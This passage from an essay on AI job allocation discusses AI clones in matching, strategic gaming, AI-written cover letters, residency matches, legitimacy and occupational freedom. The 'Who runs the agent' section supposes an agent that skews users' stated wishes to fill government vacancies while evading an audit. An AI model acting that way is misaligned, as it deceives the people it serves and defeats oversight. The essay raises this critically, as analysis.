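A more ambitious idea is to build an AI clone of each worker and employer and let the clones interview one another. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) compares searching through clones with meeting a few people in person.

In Liang's model, each person is a point with *k* coordinates, one for each attribute, such as punctuality or sense of humour. The person searching is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the other people are spread evenly through it. People closer to the centre are better matches, and a meeting reveals exactly how close someone is. A platform can compare any number of clones, but each clone is the real person's point plus random error.

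Liang proves that meeting some limited number of people beats searching an unlimited supply of clones, however small the clones' errors. With one attribute and errors of about 0.05, it takes 17 meetings. With enough attributes, two are enough. In a simulation with larger errors, meeting two people beat searching 10,000 clones once there were about 150 attributes.

This sounds like strong support for meeting people, but two meetings achieve very little in that case. The expected distance to the better of two random people is

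*k*/(*k* + 1) − *k*/((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1))

where the first term is the distance to one random person. With 150 attributes, the distance falls from 0.993 to 0.990. Two meetings win because the platform does even less to improve on picking someone at random.

The model is also hard on the clones. As the number of attributes grows, people differ less on each one, but the error in each stays the same. With the errors in the simulation, a clone's value for an attribute correlates with the real one at about 0.86 when there are five attributes, and at 0.34 when there are 150. If clones stayed very accurate however many attributes mattered, a large enough platform could find far better matches than two meetings would. (The language models that estimated personality from interviews were nowhere near that accurate.)

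The model overstates the value of meetings because it assumes they reveal the exact quality of a match, while real job interviews reveal much less. Liang also notes that the result matters less if a few attributes decide whether a match is good. That may be the case for someone who mainly wants decent pay and a short commute, but it is less likely for someone choosing a career.

Another of Liang's results raises a fairness problem. Suppose a platform has more data on some people than on others, and so makes better clones of them. Even if both groups are equally suitable, more than half the matches go to the group with more data, and this share approaches 100% as the number of attributes grows. This happens because a clone with large errors is less likely to look like a perfect match. Someone who keeps their life offline could therefore lose out on jobs to people who are no better suited to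 them.

### Who runs the agent

Whoever runs the agent may want something other than an accurate list of people's preferences. Suppose a government is short of surveyors and runs both the conversations and the match. If its agent treats every remark about liking the outdoors as a wish to be a surveyor, the government will fill the posts, and an auditor who checks only the matching procedure will find nothing wrong. Developers could cause this unintentionally just by training the agent to fill vacancies quickly.

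An agent that works for the worker would reduce this risk, although Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms might restrict outside agents. They also suggest that agents could protect job seekers who worry about how an employer will take a question, such as one about maternity leave. If both sides commit their agents to asking every legally permitted question, asking it reveals nothing about the job seeker. But an employer could also use personal knowledge against people, for instance by inferring from a woman's online activity that she is pregnant and offering her a lower salary. So an agent that knows the lowest pay *a* would accept should not work for *X*.

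### Gaming the traces

When an allocator infers wishes and traits from behaviour, people who want a different result have to change their behaviour. Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. People who know or guess how a model scores them change the data it receives, which takes effort or money, and the designer expects this when choosing a scoring rule.

Suppose a model passes everyone who scores at least 60, and a trick adds 10 points without making anyone better at the job. An applicant who would otherwise score 50 can use it to pass. The designer could raise the cutoff to 70, and if everyone used the trick, the right people would pass again. But an honest applicant who scores 65 would fail. Strategy-proof procedures are meant to prevent this penalty for honesty.

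People also adjust their behaviour when they only think they know what a model rewards. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those told to expect the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). In another experiment, people expecting an AI assessment also described themselves as more analytical than people expecting no assessment.

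Nobody had told the participants what the AI valued, but they assumed it would favour analysis over intuition. An applicant for a nursing job who made the same guess might hide something the hospital was looking for. The shifts in how people described themselves were modest, and most of the evidence comes from imagined applications. A small field test with 278 freelancers on the job platform Upwork found a similar shift, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In one study, the effect was stronger among younger people, so AI assessment could change who gets the job.

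If an allocator drew on years of messages or browsing, this pressure would extend far beyond the application. People can submit a ranked list in an afternoon, but they would have to watch what they wrote and clicked for as long as the system collected data.

### Letters that no longer show effort

A tailored cover letter used to carry information because it took time to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short proposal and a price, which ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, since it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

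After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay extra for workers who tailored their proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would succeed. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated how the earlier market would have worked if written proposals had carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The total gains to workers and employers fell by only about 1%, so gains to others offset most of the harm to strong workers.

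Other studies disagree about who benefits. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the same platform's tool made letters more tailored and increased callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models also helped weaker applicants most, but brought no extra interview invitations because they mainly improved standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his own research in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, says AI can also make differences in skill easier to see, which could happen if strong applicants benefit more from the tools than weak ones.

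A tailored letter also used to show interest, since few people would spend an hour writing to an employer they didn't want to work for. An allocator could now infer much less about people's wishes from their applications. In the Strange Loop Canon simulation, giving every shopper an agent multiplied requests to contractors by five and cut the response rate from 48% to 2%. Introducing prices recovered most of the loss. Charging for job applications would favour people with money, but limiting how many each person can send could also make an application a sign of interest again.

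Some applicants also try to manipulate résumé screeners directly, and they will keep looking for ways around the safeguards as long as a higher score gets them a job.

### A floor under predicted outcomes

An allocator could ask people what they want and still use predictions. In a follow-up to the refugee placement simulations, Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a procedure with three steps:

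1. The planner sets a floor for the average predicted outcome, such as an expected employment rate of 45%.
2. Families take turns in random order. Each gets the highest place on its list that has room and still leaves some way of assigning everyone else that meets the floor.
3. If no place on a family's list qualifies, the family waits until the end. The planner then assigns all the waiting families so as to maximize predicted outcomes.

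The procedure is strategy-proof because the predictions and the choices of earlier families determine a family's options, and its own list only selects among them. The result is also efficient within the floor, meaning that no other assignment that meets the floor would make one family happier without making another less happy. But the floor applies to the average, so it doesn't guarantee any particular family a good outcome.

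A floor on the average predicted score can remove a worker's choice. Ana and Ben can fill the nursing and surveying posts in only two ways, with average predicted scores of 6 and 7.5. If the floor is 6 and Ana chooses first, she gets nursing, but if the floor is 7, she has to take surveying, whatever she puts on her list.

With more people, the share who get a place they prefer falls gradually as the floor on predicted employment rises. In a simulation with 561 refugee families in the United States, about 25% of families got one of their top three places when the floor was low, and predicted employment was 41%. When the floor was raised as far as possible, predicted employment rose to 52%, but the share of families who got one of their top three places fell to 15%.

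These numbers depend on guesses about what the families wanted. Nobody had systematically recorded refugees' wishes, so Acharya and colleagues inferred them from the kinds of refugees who had moved away from each place. But people may stay somewhere they dislike because they can't afford to move. Under an alternative estimate that tried to allow for the cost of moving, even fewer families got one of their top three places.

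The researchers also suggest that it would be safer to use inferred wishes to set the order in which people choose. A good order can give more people one of their top choices, and the procedure stays strategy-proof if the planner fixes the order before seeing anyone's list. A wrong guess would then affect someone's place in the queue but could not overwrite their list. The order could still be unfair if it regularly put people from some backgrounds at the back.

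For a job allocator, the guarantee has two gaps. First, it may fail if people leave jobs unranked because they know too little about them, as nearly everyone would with thousands of jobs to rank. Second, it doesn't stop people from manipulating the predictions made about them. Refugees can't easily change the age or education that the predictions use, but Ana could do badly on a surveying test on purpose. If that lowered her predicted score from 8 to 4, no assignment would reach the required average of 7. The planner would have to lower that floor, and Ana could then get nursing.

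### Correcting the list

Suppose *a* can see the AI's ranking before the match and change anything in it, and the allocator uses no other information about her wishes. The final list is then her own, so strategy-proofness protects her again. If the AI's draft contains an error, she loses only the time it takes to fix it.

But she has to notice the error first. The people who left their 50 tasks half-sorted probably wouldn't check an AI's list of 5,000 jobs very closely, though they might not need to check all of it. When Rusak and colleagues simulated random groups of 50 people choosing in turn, more than 90% of matches came from the top 15 places on people's lists. Checking the top of the list carefully would therefore catch many of the errors that matter, at least where competition is similar.

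It would not catch a job that *a* would love but the AI ranked 900th. She has the right to correct the list, but no practical way to use that right for jobs she never sees. An agent could reduce the risk of missing such a job by showing her a varied sample of lower-ranked jobs and asking whether they belong there.

A person is the best authority on what she wants, so an allocator can protect her by letting her overrule its guess about her preferences. But if she could also overrule its fit scores, which predict how well she would do each job, she could give herself whatever scores got her the job she wanted, so someone else would have to check her objections to them.

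An allocator can limit the damage by using predictions only to inform employers' rankings of workers, and using each worker's corrected list to choose among willing employers. Workers would still have a reason to look better than they are, as job applicants always have, but under deferred acceptance they would have no reason to look worse.

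## What makes a central assignment legitimate

Premise 6 is that people have reason to accept the assignment. If an allocator sends Ana to surveying, it can tell her that total predicted performance went up. That explains the allocator's choice but doesn't give Ana a reason to accept it.

An allocator is legitimate if the people it assigns have good reason to accept its right to decide, even when a decision goes against them. For example, when a football referee wrongly disallows a goal, the players have a reason to carry on because both teams agreed to the rules before anyone knew whom the mistakes would hurt. A spectator who made the correct call would have no right to enforce it.

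An assignment can therefore be right or efficient without being legitimate. Fairness doesn't make it legitimate either. If a hacker broke into a hospital's computers and reassigned the nurses by an honest lottery, every nurse would have had the same chance, but none would have a reason to report to the new ward. People may also accept an illegitimate assignment out of fear, or because they don't know that someone rigged the lottery. Sociologists since Max Weber have often used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an authority has the right to rule. Surveys can measure that belief, but it can be mistaken.

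Five conditions seem likely to give people the right kind of reason:

- *Public rules.* People can find out in advance how the allocator decides.
- *Relevant criteria.* The allocator uses only factors that bear on who should get the job.
- *A voice in the design.* The people it will assign, or their representatives, help to set the rules. (A ranked list gives someone a voice only in their own case.)
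- *A real alternative.* Someone who rejects the result has another acceptable way to work.
- *Correction.* Someone can find and fix mistakes before they do lasting harm.

Medicine provides the best test cases for what makes a central assignment legitimate. The United States and Britain both assign most of their new doctors centrally, and doctors in both countries have fought over how it is done.

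### A match that doctors cannot refuse

The American residency match meets some of these conditions well. Its procedure is public, applicants submit their own lists, and students' complaints in the 1990s led to a redesign that favours applicants. But the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the non-profit that runs the match, requires applicants to take the posts they get. Only the NRMP can release them, and only for serious and unforeseen hardship.

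According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), an interim report by the committee's majority staff, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) can bar someone who breaks a match commitment from future matches for one to three years, or permanently. The staff reproduce the record of a doctor who matched to a specialist post starting in July 2024. In March she told the hospital she could not come, and the NRMP barred her until June 2025.

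A ban is a heavy penalty because a doctor needs residency training to get a licence, and the match now covers nearly all residency posts. The committee's staff attribute part of this coverage to an "all in" rule, which requires a hospital programme that uses the match to fill all its posts through it or another national match. Within two years of the rule, the number of posts in the match grew by nearly 11%.

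In a letter to medical educators, the NRMP (2025) points out that it is one of several organisations that run residency matches. In practice, applicants have little choice among them, because the hospitals choose which match to use. The *Statement for the Record* (2025) of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) explains that each specialty tries to have all its programmes in the same match, so someone who wants to be a urologist can't look for one with less strict rules.

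### The dispute over pay

In May 2002, three doctors sued the NRMP, several medical organisations and some teaching hospitals under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices or wages. They argued that the match replaced bargaining with a central allocation and so held down residents' pay. In February 2004, a federal court refused to dismiss the case against the main defendants. It found that the doctors had alleged enough for the case to go on, but did not decide whether they were right.

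Two months later, Congress passed an exemption as part of a law on pension funding. The exemption declared that running or joining a residency match does not violate antitrust law, and it barred using the match as evidence in antitrust cases. When the court dismissed the suit that August, the judge wrote that the doctors had won "a significant victory in court" and that Congress had "snatched it away."

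The majority staff want Congress to consider repealing the exemption. First-year residents earned $66,712 on average in 2024, which the staff calculate was less, after inflation, than in 1971. Nurse practitioners, who have less training, earned about twice as much. Residents' pay also varies little. The middle half of first-year salaries spans $9,000, compared with more than $39,000 for nurse practitioners, and over 95% of hospitals pay all their new residents the same.

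The NRMP replies that it does not set pay and that applicants are free to negotiate. It attributes low pay to government funding and to the large number of applicants for each place. The AAMC adds that without a match, applicants might compete by offering to work for less, which would favour those who could afford to.

Both sides are partly right about negotiation. The rules allow applicants to ask for more money, but forbid applicants and hospitals from asking each other for a commitment before the match. An applicant therefore can't use one hospital's offer to bargain with another. One of the two doctors the staff interviewed said he could otherwise have used an offer from a lower-ranked programme to negotiate more pay at a higher-ranked one.

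Low pay could still have other causes. *Matching and Price Competition* (Bulow and Levin, 2005) models how a match might lower pay. Suppose three hospitals have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, as do three doctors, and a doctor's work is worth the doctor's quality times the hospital's. If hospitals could make a different offer to each doctor, the strongest doctor would go to the best hospital and the weakest to the worst. The middle doctor would have to earn at least 1 more than the weakest, or the worst hospital would outbid the middle one for her. The strongest would have to earn at least 2 more than the middle doctor, for the same reason.

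In the model of the match, each hospital instead announces a single salary before it knows whom it will get, and the best doctor goes to the hospital that pays most. A hospital that raises its salary to attract a top doctor has to pay it even if it hires someone else. The best hospital also competes only with weaker ones, so it can usually get a good doctor at a low salary.

| | Separate offers (lowest competitive wages) | One salary per hospital (average result) |
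|---|---|---|
| Weakest doctor | 0 | 0.02 |
| Middle doctor | 1 | 0.73 |
| Strongest doctor | 3 | 1.56 |
| All three doctors | 4 | 2.31 |
| All three hospitals | 10 | 11.33 |

Total value falls only from 14 to 13.64, because most of the doctors still go to the right hospitals. But the doctors lose more than two fifths of their pay, and the strongest doctor loses the most. The hospitals keep nearly four fifths of what the doctors lose. An assignment can therefore be efficient and still leave the people it assigns worse off.

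The committee's staff cite this model as confirmation that matches distort salaries. Bulow and Levin, however, say they are not arguing against a centralized match. In their model, the harm comes from each hospital paying all its recruits the same. They note that law firms and investment banks, which have no match, may do this too.

The economists Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth looked for the effect in fellowships, the specialist training that some doctors take after residency. Some fellowships used a match and others did not. As Croasdale (2003) reported for the American Medical Association's newspaper, they compared specialties within the same hospitals and found no significant difference in pay. They later studied gastroenterology, which had stopped using its match for some years. Pay did not change when it left, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Does the medical residency match lower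 salaries for residents?*

Dotson and Curtin (2026) go further in *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education*, saying that the fellowship comparison has discredited the link between the match and low pay. That claim is too strong, because if a hospital has one pay scale for all its trainees, as the committee's staff found at Stanford, it will pay fellows outside the match the same as fellows inside it, even if the match lowered the whole scale. Dotson directs a residency programme, and Curtin is the NRMP's chief operating officer. Roth also designed the current matching procedure, although that is no reason to doubt the salary figures.

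*An Empirical Model of the Medical Match*, by the economist Nikhil Agarwal, offers an explanation that fits both findings. Doctors accept lower pay for places at prestigious hospitals, as if they were paying tuition. Agarwal estimates that this lowers salaries by an average of $23,000, and it would do so even without a match. The match is therefore probably not the main reason for low pay, though it may contribute.

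The match is even less to blame for doctors who get no place. At a May 2025 hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *The MATCH Monopoly* (2025), subcommittee chairman Scott Fitzgerald said that about one applicant in five had gone without a place the year before. In 2025, 52,498 people registered for 43,237 places, so at least 9,261 would have missed out under any system, and the staff counted at least 9,426 who did.

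Senator Mike Lee's office, in *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026), gives a similar figure but applies it to American medical graduates. The figure is far off for that group, since the NRMP placed about 98% of final-year American students in 2025. Most of the applicants it did not place had trained abroad or graduated earlier.

### Who may judge the match

The way Congress ended the lawsuit matters more for legitimacy than the size of the pay effect. The doctors had no say in whether the match should exist, and few could refuse to join it. They could make the match's operators justify the rules only in court, and Congress removed that option through an unrelated bill. The doctors complained that Congress had held no hearings or significant debate.

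The exemption covers only taking part in a match and does not permit hospitals to fix wages, so the NRMP calls it narrow. But doctors who can't mention the match in court will struggle to prove that hospitals used it to fix wages, and the 2002 case collapsed for that reason.

Defenders of the exemption reasonably reply that even a weak lawsuit could have frightened hospitals away from the match, which had ended decades of rushed and coercive offers. One estimate put the possible damages in the 2002 case at $9 billion. That risk is a good reason to protect the match from ruin, but a weaker reason to prevent courts from examining it, since Congress could have limited damages or set up another body to hear complaints.

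Representative Victoria Spartz introduced a repeal bill in April 2025, and Lee introduced a Senate version a year later. Neither would abolish the match. The House bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3018 (119th) Bill Overview*. Doctors now also complain about the application stage, before the match. *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency* (Roth, 2026) describes an Arizona doctor's antitrust suit against the AAMC, whose online service handles most applications. Online forms have made it easy to apply to dozens of hospitals, with a fee for each, so applicants can resent the process even when the match itself is well designed.

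People in medical education mostly trust the match. The NRMP's *CEO Message 2025-2026* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which 87% of respondents trusted the NRMP to run the match correctly and 83% thought it promoted fairness. The NRMP ran the survey itself, and someone can trust it to apply the rules correctly while thinking the rules are unjust. Still, such high trust suggests that doctors will tolerate a binding assignment when they understand the procedure and wrote their own lists.

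### Britain's 2007 failure

British doctors had no such trust in the Medical Training Application Service, an online system the government introduced in 2007 to fill specialist training posts. It replaced many separate local competitions with a national one. There were far more applicants than posts, and each applicant could choose only four combinations of specialty and region.

The main complaint was about the application form, which gave a lot of weight to short written answers on subjects such as teamwork and little to experience or qualifications. The people who drew up the shortlists did not see applicants' CVs. Many doctors with excellent records got no interviews, while others with less experience got several. Nearly all the training posts were in the same competition, so a doctor who failed could not simply apply to another hospital.

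Thousands of doctors protested in London that March. The government promised more interviews, but in April it emerged that applicants' personal details had been visible on the internet. In May, the health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, abandoned the plan to match doctors to posts through the system, and local offices made the offers instead.

The campaign group RemedyUK challenged the process in court and lost. The judge ruled the process lawful but accepted that many junior doctors had a justified grievance. So a process can be legal without giving the people who lose a good reason to accept it, as the American doctors also found when Congress changed the law.

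The government asked John Tooke, a professor of medicine, to lead an independent inquiry. His final report, *Aspiring to Excellence* (2008), criticised the reform behind the system as well as the software. It found that the reform had no clear purpose, that too many bodies shared responsibility for it, and that the medical profession had too little influence on it. Medical organisations had sat on the committees, but this helped doctors little because nobody with the power to delay the launch had to listen to them.

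The failure most clearly supports the conditions that criteria be relevant and that errors be correctable. Doctors objected that the form measured the wrong things, and the government tried to repair the system while people's careers depended on it. Both problems were worse because doctors had no alternative. A bad form does more harm when the whole country uses it than when one hospital does, because it can cost someone a career.

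### A random rank

New British doctors start in the Foundation Programme, two years of general training in a hospital region. Until 2023, the organisers ranked applicants by a score, half based on academic performance and half on a *situational judgement test*, which asks how a doctor should respond to problems at work. The highest scorer got their first choice, and the organisers worked down the list from there.

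For doctors starting in 2024, the organisers replaced the score with a computer-generated random rank, partly because medical schools graded students differently, which made academic scores hard to compare. Students found the test and the competition for grades stressful, and there were concerns that the scores put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The organisers also wanted more people to get their first choice.

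About three quarters of people got their first choice in 2024, a slightly larger share than the year before. But we can't attribute the increase to the random ranking, because the organisers also changed how they used it. The computer now goes through the ranking twice. On the first pass, it gives people their first choice if a place is still available and otherwise skips them. On the second, it gives everyone left over the remaining region they prefer most.

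Suppose that London, Yorkshire and Wales have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Result with one pass | Result with two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ranked 1 | London | Wales | London | London |
| Doctor ranked 2 | London | Yorkshire | Yorkshire | Wales |
| Doctor ranked 3 | Yorkshire | London | Wales | Yorkshire |

With two passes, two doctors get their first choice instead of one. This happens whatever order the computer puts them in, because the first pass always gives each region as many of the people who put it first as it can take. But the procedure is no longer strategy-proof, because the second doctor would have got Yorkshire by putting it first. If applicants realise this, some will name a safer region as their first choice, and the share recorded as getting their first choice will overstate how many got the region they most wanted.

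After the change, some students were relieved to be rid of the test, while others were angry that years of hard work no longer counted and that bad luck could send them far from home. People with special circumstances, such as caring for a child or relative, can ask for a particular region before the draw. There have also been more applicants than funded places, so some new doctors found out late where they would work, which no ranking could have prevented.

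The organisers kept the random rank for 2025 and 2026. In January 2026, the government introduced a bill to give graduates of British medical schools priority for training places. This kind of priority changes who competes for the places, and Parliament could debate it openly.

The condition that criteria should be relevant is better stated as a rule that an allocator should not present a factor as relevant when it isn't. A lottery seems to break the original condition, since a random number has nothing to do with medicine, but it meets the revised one because the number isn't presented as a measure of anything. A low random rank is just bad luck, whereas an official body that ranks students by test score tells those with low scores that others deserve the place more. If the test can't support that judgement, using a lottery is more honest.

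A lottery is also much easier to justify here than it would be for assigning occupations, such as deciding who becomes a doctor and who becomes a surveyor. All the applicants will be doctors wherever they go, and most will move on after two years.

### What people accept in experiments

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman tested some of these conditions in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). People read short descriptions of decisions that companies made with algorithms and rated how legitimate each decision was. Martin and Waldman randomly varied how important the decision was, what data the algorithm used, whether the outcome was good or bad, and what safeguards the company offered, so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

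Good outcomes made decisions seem more legitimate, but notifying people about the algorithm and assessing its impact generally did not. Offering an appeal helped when the outcome was bad, which is when an allocator most needs people to accept its decision. But when the algorithm used arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or someone's race, neither a good outcome nor an appeal could make up for it.

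These results fit the British case, in which promises of extra interviews did not save a form that doctors thought measured the wrong things. They also suggest that an allocator can't make bad criteria legitimate by adding an appeals office. But the participants judged descriptions of other people's cases and had nothing at stake. The experiment also measured perceived legitimacy, which a company could raise by hiding the dubious factors.

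The finding may not count against lotteries, even though the day of the week is as arbitrary as a random rank. A possible reason is that people expect a company's algorithm to judge a case on its merits but know that a lottery doesn't. This is a guess, because Martin and Waldman did not test open lotteries.

### Conditions an allocator would struggle to meet

The cases most strongly support using relevant criteria and having a way to correct mistakes. Giving people a say in the design matters too, but only if they can change something. The importance of a real alternative is harder to judge, because the American match lacks one and still has wide support. Without an alternative, the standard for everything else seems higher, because people who can't leave need to know that the rules are sound and that someone independent can check them.

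Publishing the rules of an allocator that used inferred traits would help Ana less than the NRMP's published procedure helps an applicant. The applicant knows what was on her list, so she can understand why she got her second choice. Ana could read all of the allocator's code and still not know why it gave her an 8 for surveying, or whether the score came from her exam results or from the way she talks. (Italian courts have faced a similar problem with an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools.) If the allocator disclosed exactly what raised the score, she could also use that information to lower it.

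Relevance would be even harder to show. The 2007 form at least asked doctors about their work. Anyone using an allocator that scored photographs or voices would have to explain why those should decide someone's occupation, and the weak correlations reported for such scores would offer little justification. Even on a conventional test with a validity of 0.3, scores are only somewhat relevant on average. That may be enough for an employer choosing among applicants, but it is a weak reason to give someone for assigning her to work she did not choose.

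Mistakes in an AI's job assignments would be harder to correct than mistakes in either medical system, where an applicant can fix her ranked list before the deadline. If Ana says that she would be a poor surveyor, nobody can check until she has trained as one, and by then she may have lost years to the wrong job. An appeals body could correct factual errors, such as a missing qualification, but would have little basis for overruling a prediction.

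Giving workers a voice in the design is the condition an allocator could most easily meet. Their representatives could help choose which traits it may use and how much people's wishes count. Doctors, however, share a profession, and their unions and colleges can speak for them. An allocator for the whole workforce would need representatives for nurses, surveyors and school leavers who have no occupation yet, and these groups' interests would often conflict.

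People would have fewer alternatives to accepting an assignment as the allocator covered more kinds of job. A doctor who refuses an American residency post can still work outside medicine, though at great sacrifice. If one allocator assigned every kind of job, no one could refuse an assignment and find work elsewhere. The allocator could leave some posts open to ordinary applications, but the "all in" rule suggests that the people who run a match have reasons to close such gaps. Each post that employers fill privately leaves fewer for the match and makes it more tempting for the next employer to leave.

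## Freedom to choose an occupation

Most of the objections so far concern an allocator's mistakes, such as inaccurate scores, biased errors and wrong guesses about what people want. But if people have a right to choose their work, and good results can't override that right, then even an AI that made no such mistakes could wrong them. Premise 6 would then fail however much the technology improved.

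### What the right covers

Occupational freedom means that nobody may force a person to take a job or stay in one, but it does not entitle anyone to whatever job they want. If a hospital chooses Ben over Ana for a nursing post, Ana keeps her freedom because she can try another hospital or another kind of work. A rule that nurses need a licence also leaves her free, provided she can try to earn one. But if the state orders her to become a surveyor, it takes away her freedom, even if she turns out to like surveying.

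Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to "free choice of employment". HRE USA, a human rights education group, quotes it alongside a 1966 covenant that protects the opportunity to earn a living by work a person "freely chooses or accepts". The International Labour Organization's 1964 convention on employment policy commits countries that ratify it to promote "freely chosen employment". Article 12 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is more specific. It lets Germans choose their occupation, place of work and place of training, according to the translation on the Protection of Conscience Project's website. An allocator that let people choose nursing but decided which town they worked in would therefore restrict the German right.

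These laws show that many states have formally accepted occupational freedom, but not why it should outweigh the benefits of better matching.

### Liberty, equality and output

One explanation comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society protects certain basic liberties before it pursues economic gains. Applied to an allocator, the argument is:

1. A just society may not give up basic liberties for economic gains.
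2. Free choice of occupation is a basic liberty.
3. Ordering people into jobs takes that liberty away.
4. So a just society may not order people into jobs to raise output.

None of these steps depends on the allocator making mistakes. But Rawls usually left free choice of occupation off his lists of basic liberties. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, thinks a charitable reading includes it, because Rawls valued choosing one's work as a way for people to realize and express themselves. That reason is less convincing for someone who works only for the money.

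The egalitarian philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether a society could have occupational freedom, equality and efficiency all at once. In Lang's version of his example, Sarah can be a doctor or a gardener in a society where everyone is paid £20,000. She would do so much good as a doctor that other people would gain even if they had to pay her £50,000.

| Sarah's job | Equal? | Efficient? | Sarah's preference |
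|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor on £50,000 | No | Yes | First |
| Gardener on £20,000 | Yes | No | Second |
| Doctor on £20,000 | Yes | Yes | Third |

("Efficient" means that no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Gardening fails this test because Sarah and everyone else would prefer her to be a doctor on £50,000.)

Only Sarah's least favourite option is both equal and efficient, so it looks as if the state would have to force her into it. Cohen replied that she should choose it herself out of a commitment to equality. She would still be acting freely because she would be following her own moral convictions, and he thought the state should not force her if she refused.

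Berkey (2026), in *Productive Justice*, describes the philosopher Paula Casal's objection that a society-wide ethos of this kind is itself incompatible with occupational freedom. One defense of her view is that people need several morally acceptable careers to choose from, not just a legal right to do wrong. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, similarly argues that justice lets people choose work for a wide range of reasons, and that they can justify much of the resulting inequality to others. The dispute depends partly on definitions, and *Solving which trilemma?* points out that equality, efficiency and occupational freedom each have many interpretations.

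The legal freedom that Cohen accepted is enough to rule out a binding allocator. But Casal's worry could apply even to an AI that only gave advice. At present, Sarah can honestly say she doesn't know which job would let her do the most good. If an accurate AI told her and everyone else, she might face a lot of pressure to take that job.

### Why not force Sarah?

Cohen rejected force for several reasons. Two were that people would hide their talents to avoid being sent to jobs they disliked, and that planners would lack the information to assign jobs well. Both depend on the planners' ignorance, so a perfect allocator would have neither problem.

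He also worried that force would make it hard for people to act from a sense of justice. Lang replies that someone can refrain from murder because it is wrong, even though the law forbids it. Sarah could likewise become a doctor out of conviction, even if the law required it.

Cohen's remaining objection was that the state would have to control people using intimate knowledge of what pleases and bores them. He called this an "invasion of the inner economy". This applies especially to an AI that infers people's traits and wishes, since it works by collecting such knowledge. But the objection doesn't fully explain what is wrong with forcing people into jobs, because a state that assigned jobs by lottery would still be conscripting people, even if it knew nothing about their personalities.

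Otsuka (2008), in *Freedom of occupational choice*, also finds Cohen's explanation inadequate. He proposes that forced assignment is wrong because people own themselves and so have a right to control their own labour. A familiar difficulty for this view is Robert Nozick's argument that anyone who rejects forced labour must also reject taxing people to redistribute income. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, argues that Cohen's case against coerced labour fails partly because Cohen accepted coercive taxation.

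Otsuka thinks self-ownership can explain why taxes are acceptable and forced job assignment isn't. The two differ greatly in practice, at least, because an income tax takes some of what a worker earns in whatever job she chooses, whereas an assignment determines what she does all day.

Cohen conceded that if a truly just state could overcome its lack of information, he would see nothing wrong with its passing laws about who does which job, as long as it didn't enforce them by coercion. This concession matters more now than when he wrote. Lang argues that it leads to conscription, because once such a law is justified, it is hard to say why the state should stop enforcing it when someone no longer wants to comply.

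This is a good objection to passing the law, but it doesn't show that the state may make Sarah follow advice because the advice is accurate. Knowing what she ought to do doesn't give the state the right to force her to do it.

### When people go without a doctor

Lucas Stanczyk makes a stronger case for directing labour, because it starts from basic needs instead of full equality. Berkey sets out three claims that Stanczyk thinks many people accept but that cannot all be true:

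- People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal occupation.
- The state may not force people into jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as with conscription for national defence.
- Justice entitles everyone to more than basic liberties, including things like basic medical care.

A poor region may lack medical care because no doctor will work there. If doctors do nothing wrong by staying away, and it would be wrong for the state to make them go, it is hard to explain why the lack of care is unjust. Higher pay may attract some doctors, but a poor country often can't match what rich countries offer.

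If the burdens are shared fairly, Stanczyk would let a state require doctors to serve for a time in underserved areas in return for free training, and restrict emigration by newly trained doctors. He argues that this respects occupational freedom because anyone who objects can choose another profession.

Berkey replies that too many people might do so. In his example, a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year and trains enough of them. It then introduces two years of compulsory service, which puts people off medicine, and trains only 800. To guarantee care, it might have to conscript people into medical school. Berkey prefers to say that individuals can have a duty to do needed work. People may ignore a voluntary duty, so it doesn't guarantee care either, but it helps explain why the lack of care is unjust.

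Stanczyk (2016) argues in *Managing skilled migration* that a student's signature can't by itself justify a scheme that withholds diplomas to stop graduates moving abroad, because people can't sign away a basic liberty. For the same reason, if you sign a contract to stay in someone's house for two years, the police still may not keep you there.

Stanczyk suggests that basic needs might justify such schemes, because freedom is worth little to people who lack the conditions to use it. But he acknowledges that nobody has adequately explained the limits of this justification. It must have some, since few people would let the state take a healthy person's kidney to save someone else.

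Even if Stanczyk is right, his argument supports much less than full assignment. It covers temporary service in work that people urgently need, whereas moving Ana to surveying only raises predicted output from 12 to 15. It also requires that burdens be shared fairly, and an allocator that matched people by ability might keep sending the same capable people to the hardest jobs.

### Graduates placed by the state

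Communist states assigned graduates to jobs on a large scale. The Soviet Union generally required university graduates to work for three years where officials placed them, in return for their free education. China also assigned graduates to workplaces, but from the 1980s it increasingly let graduates and employers choose each other. By about 2000, most graduates were finding their own jobs.

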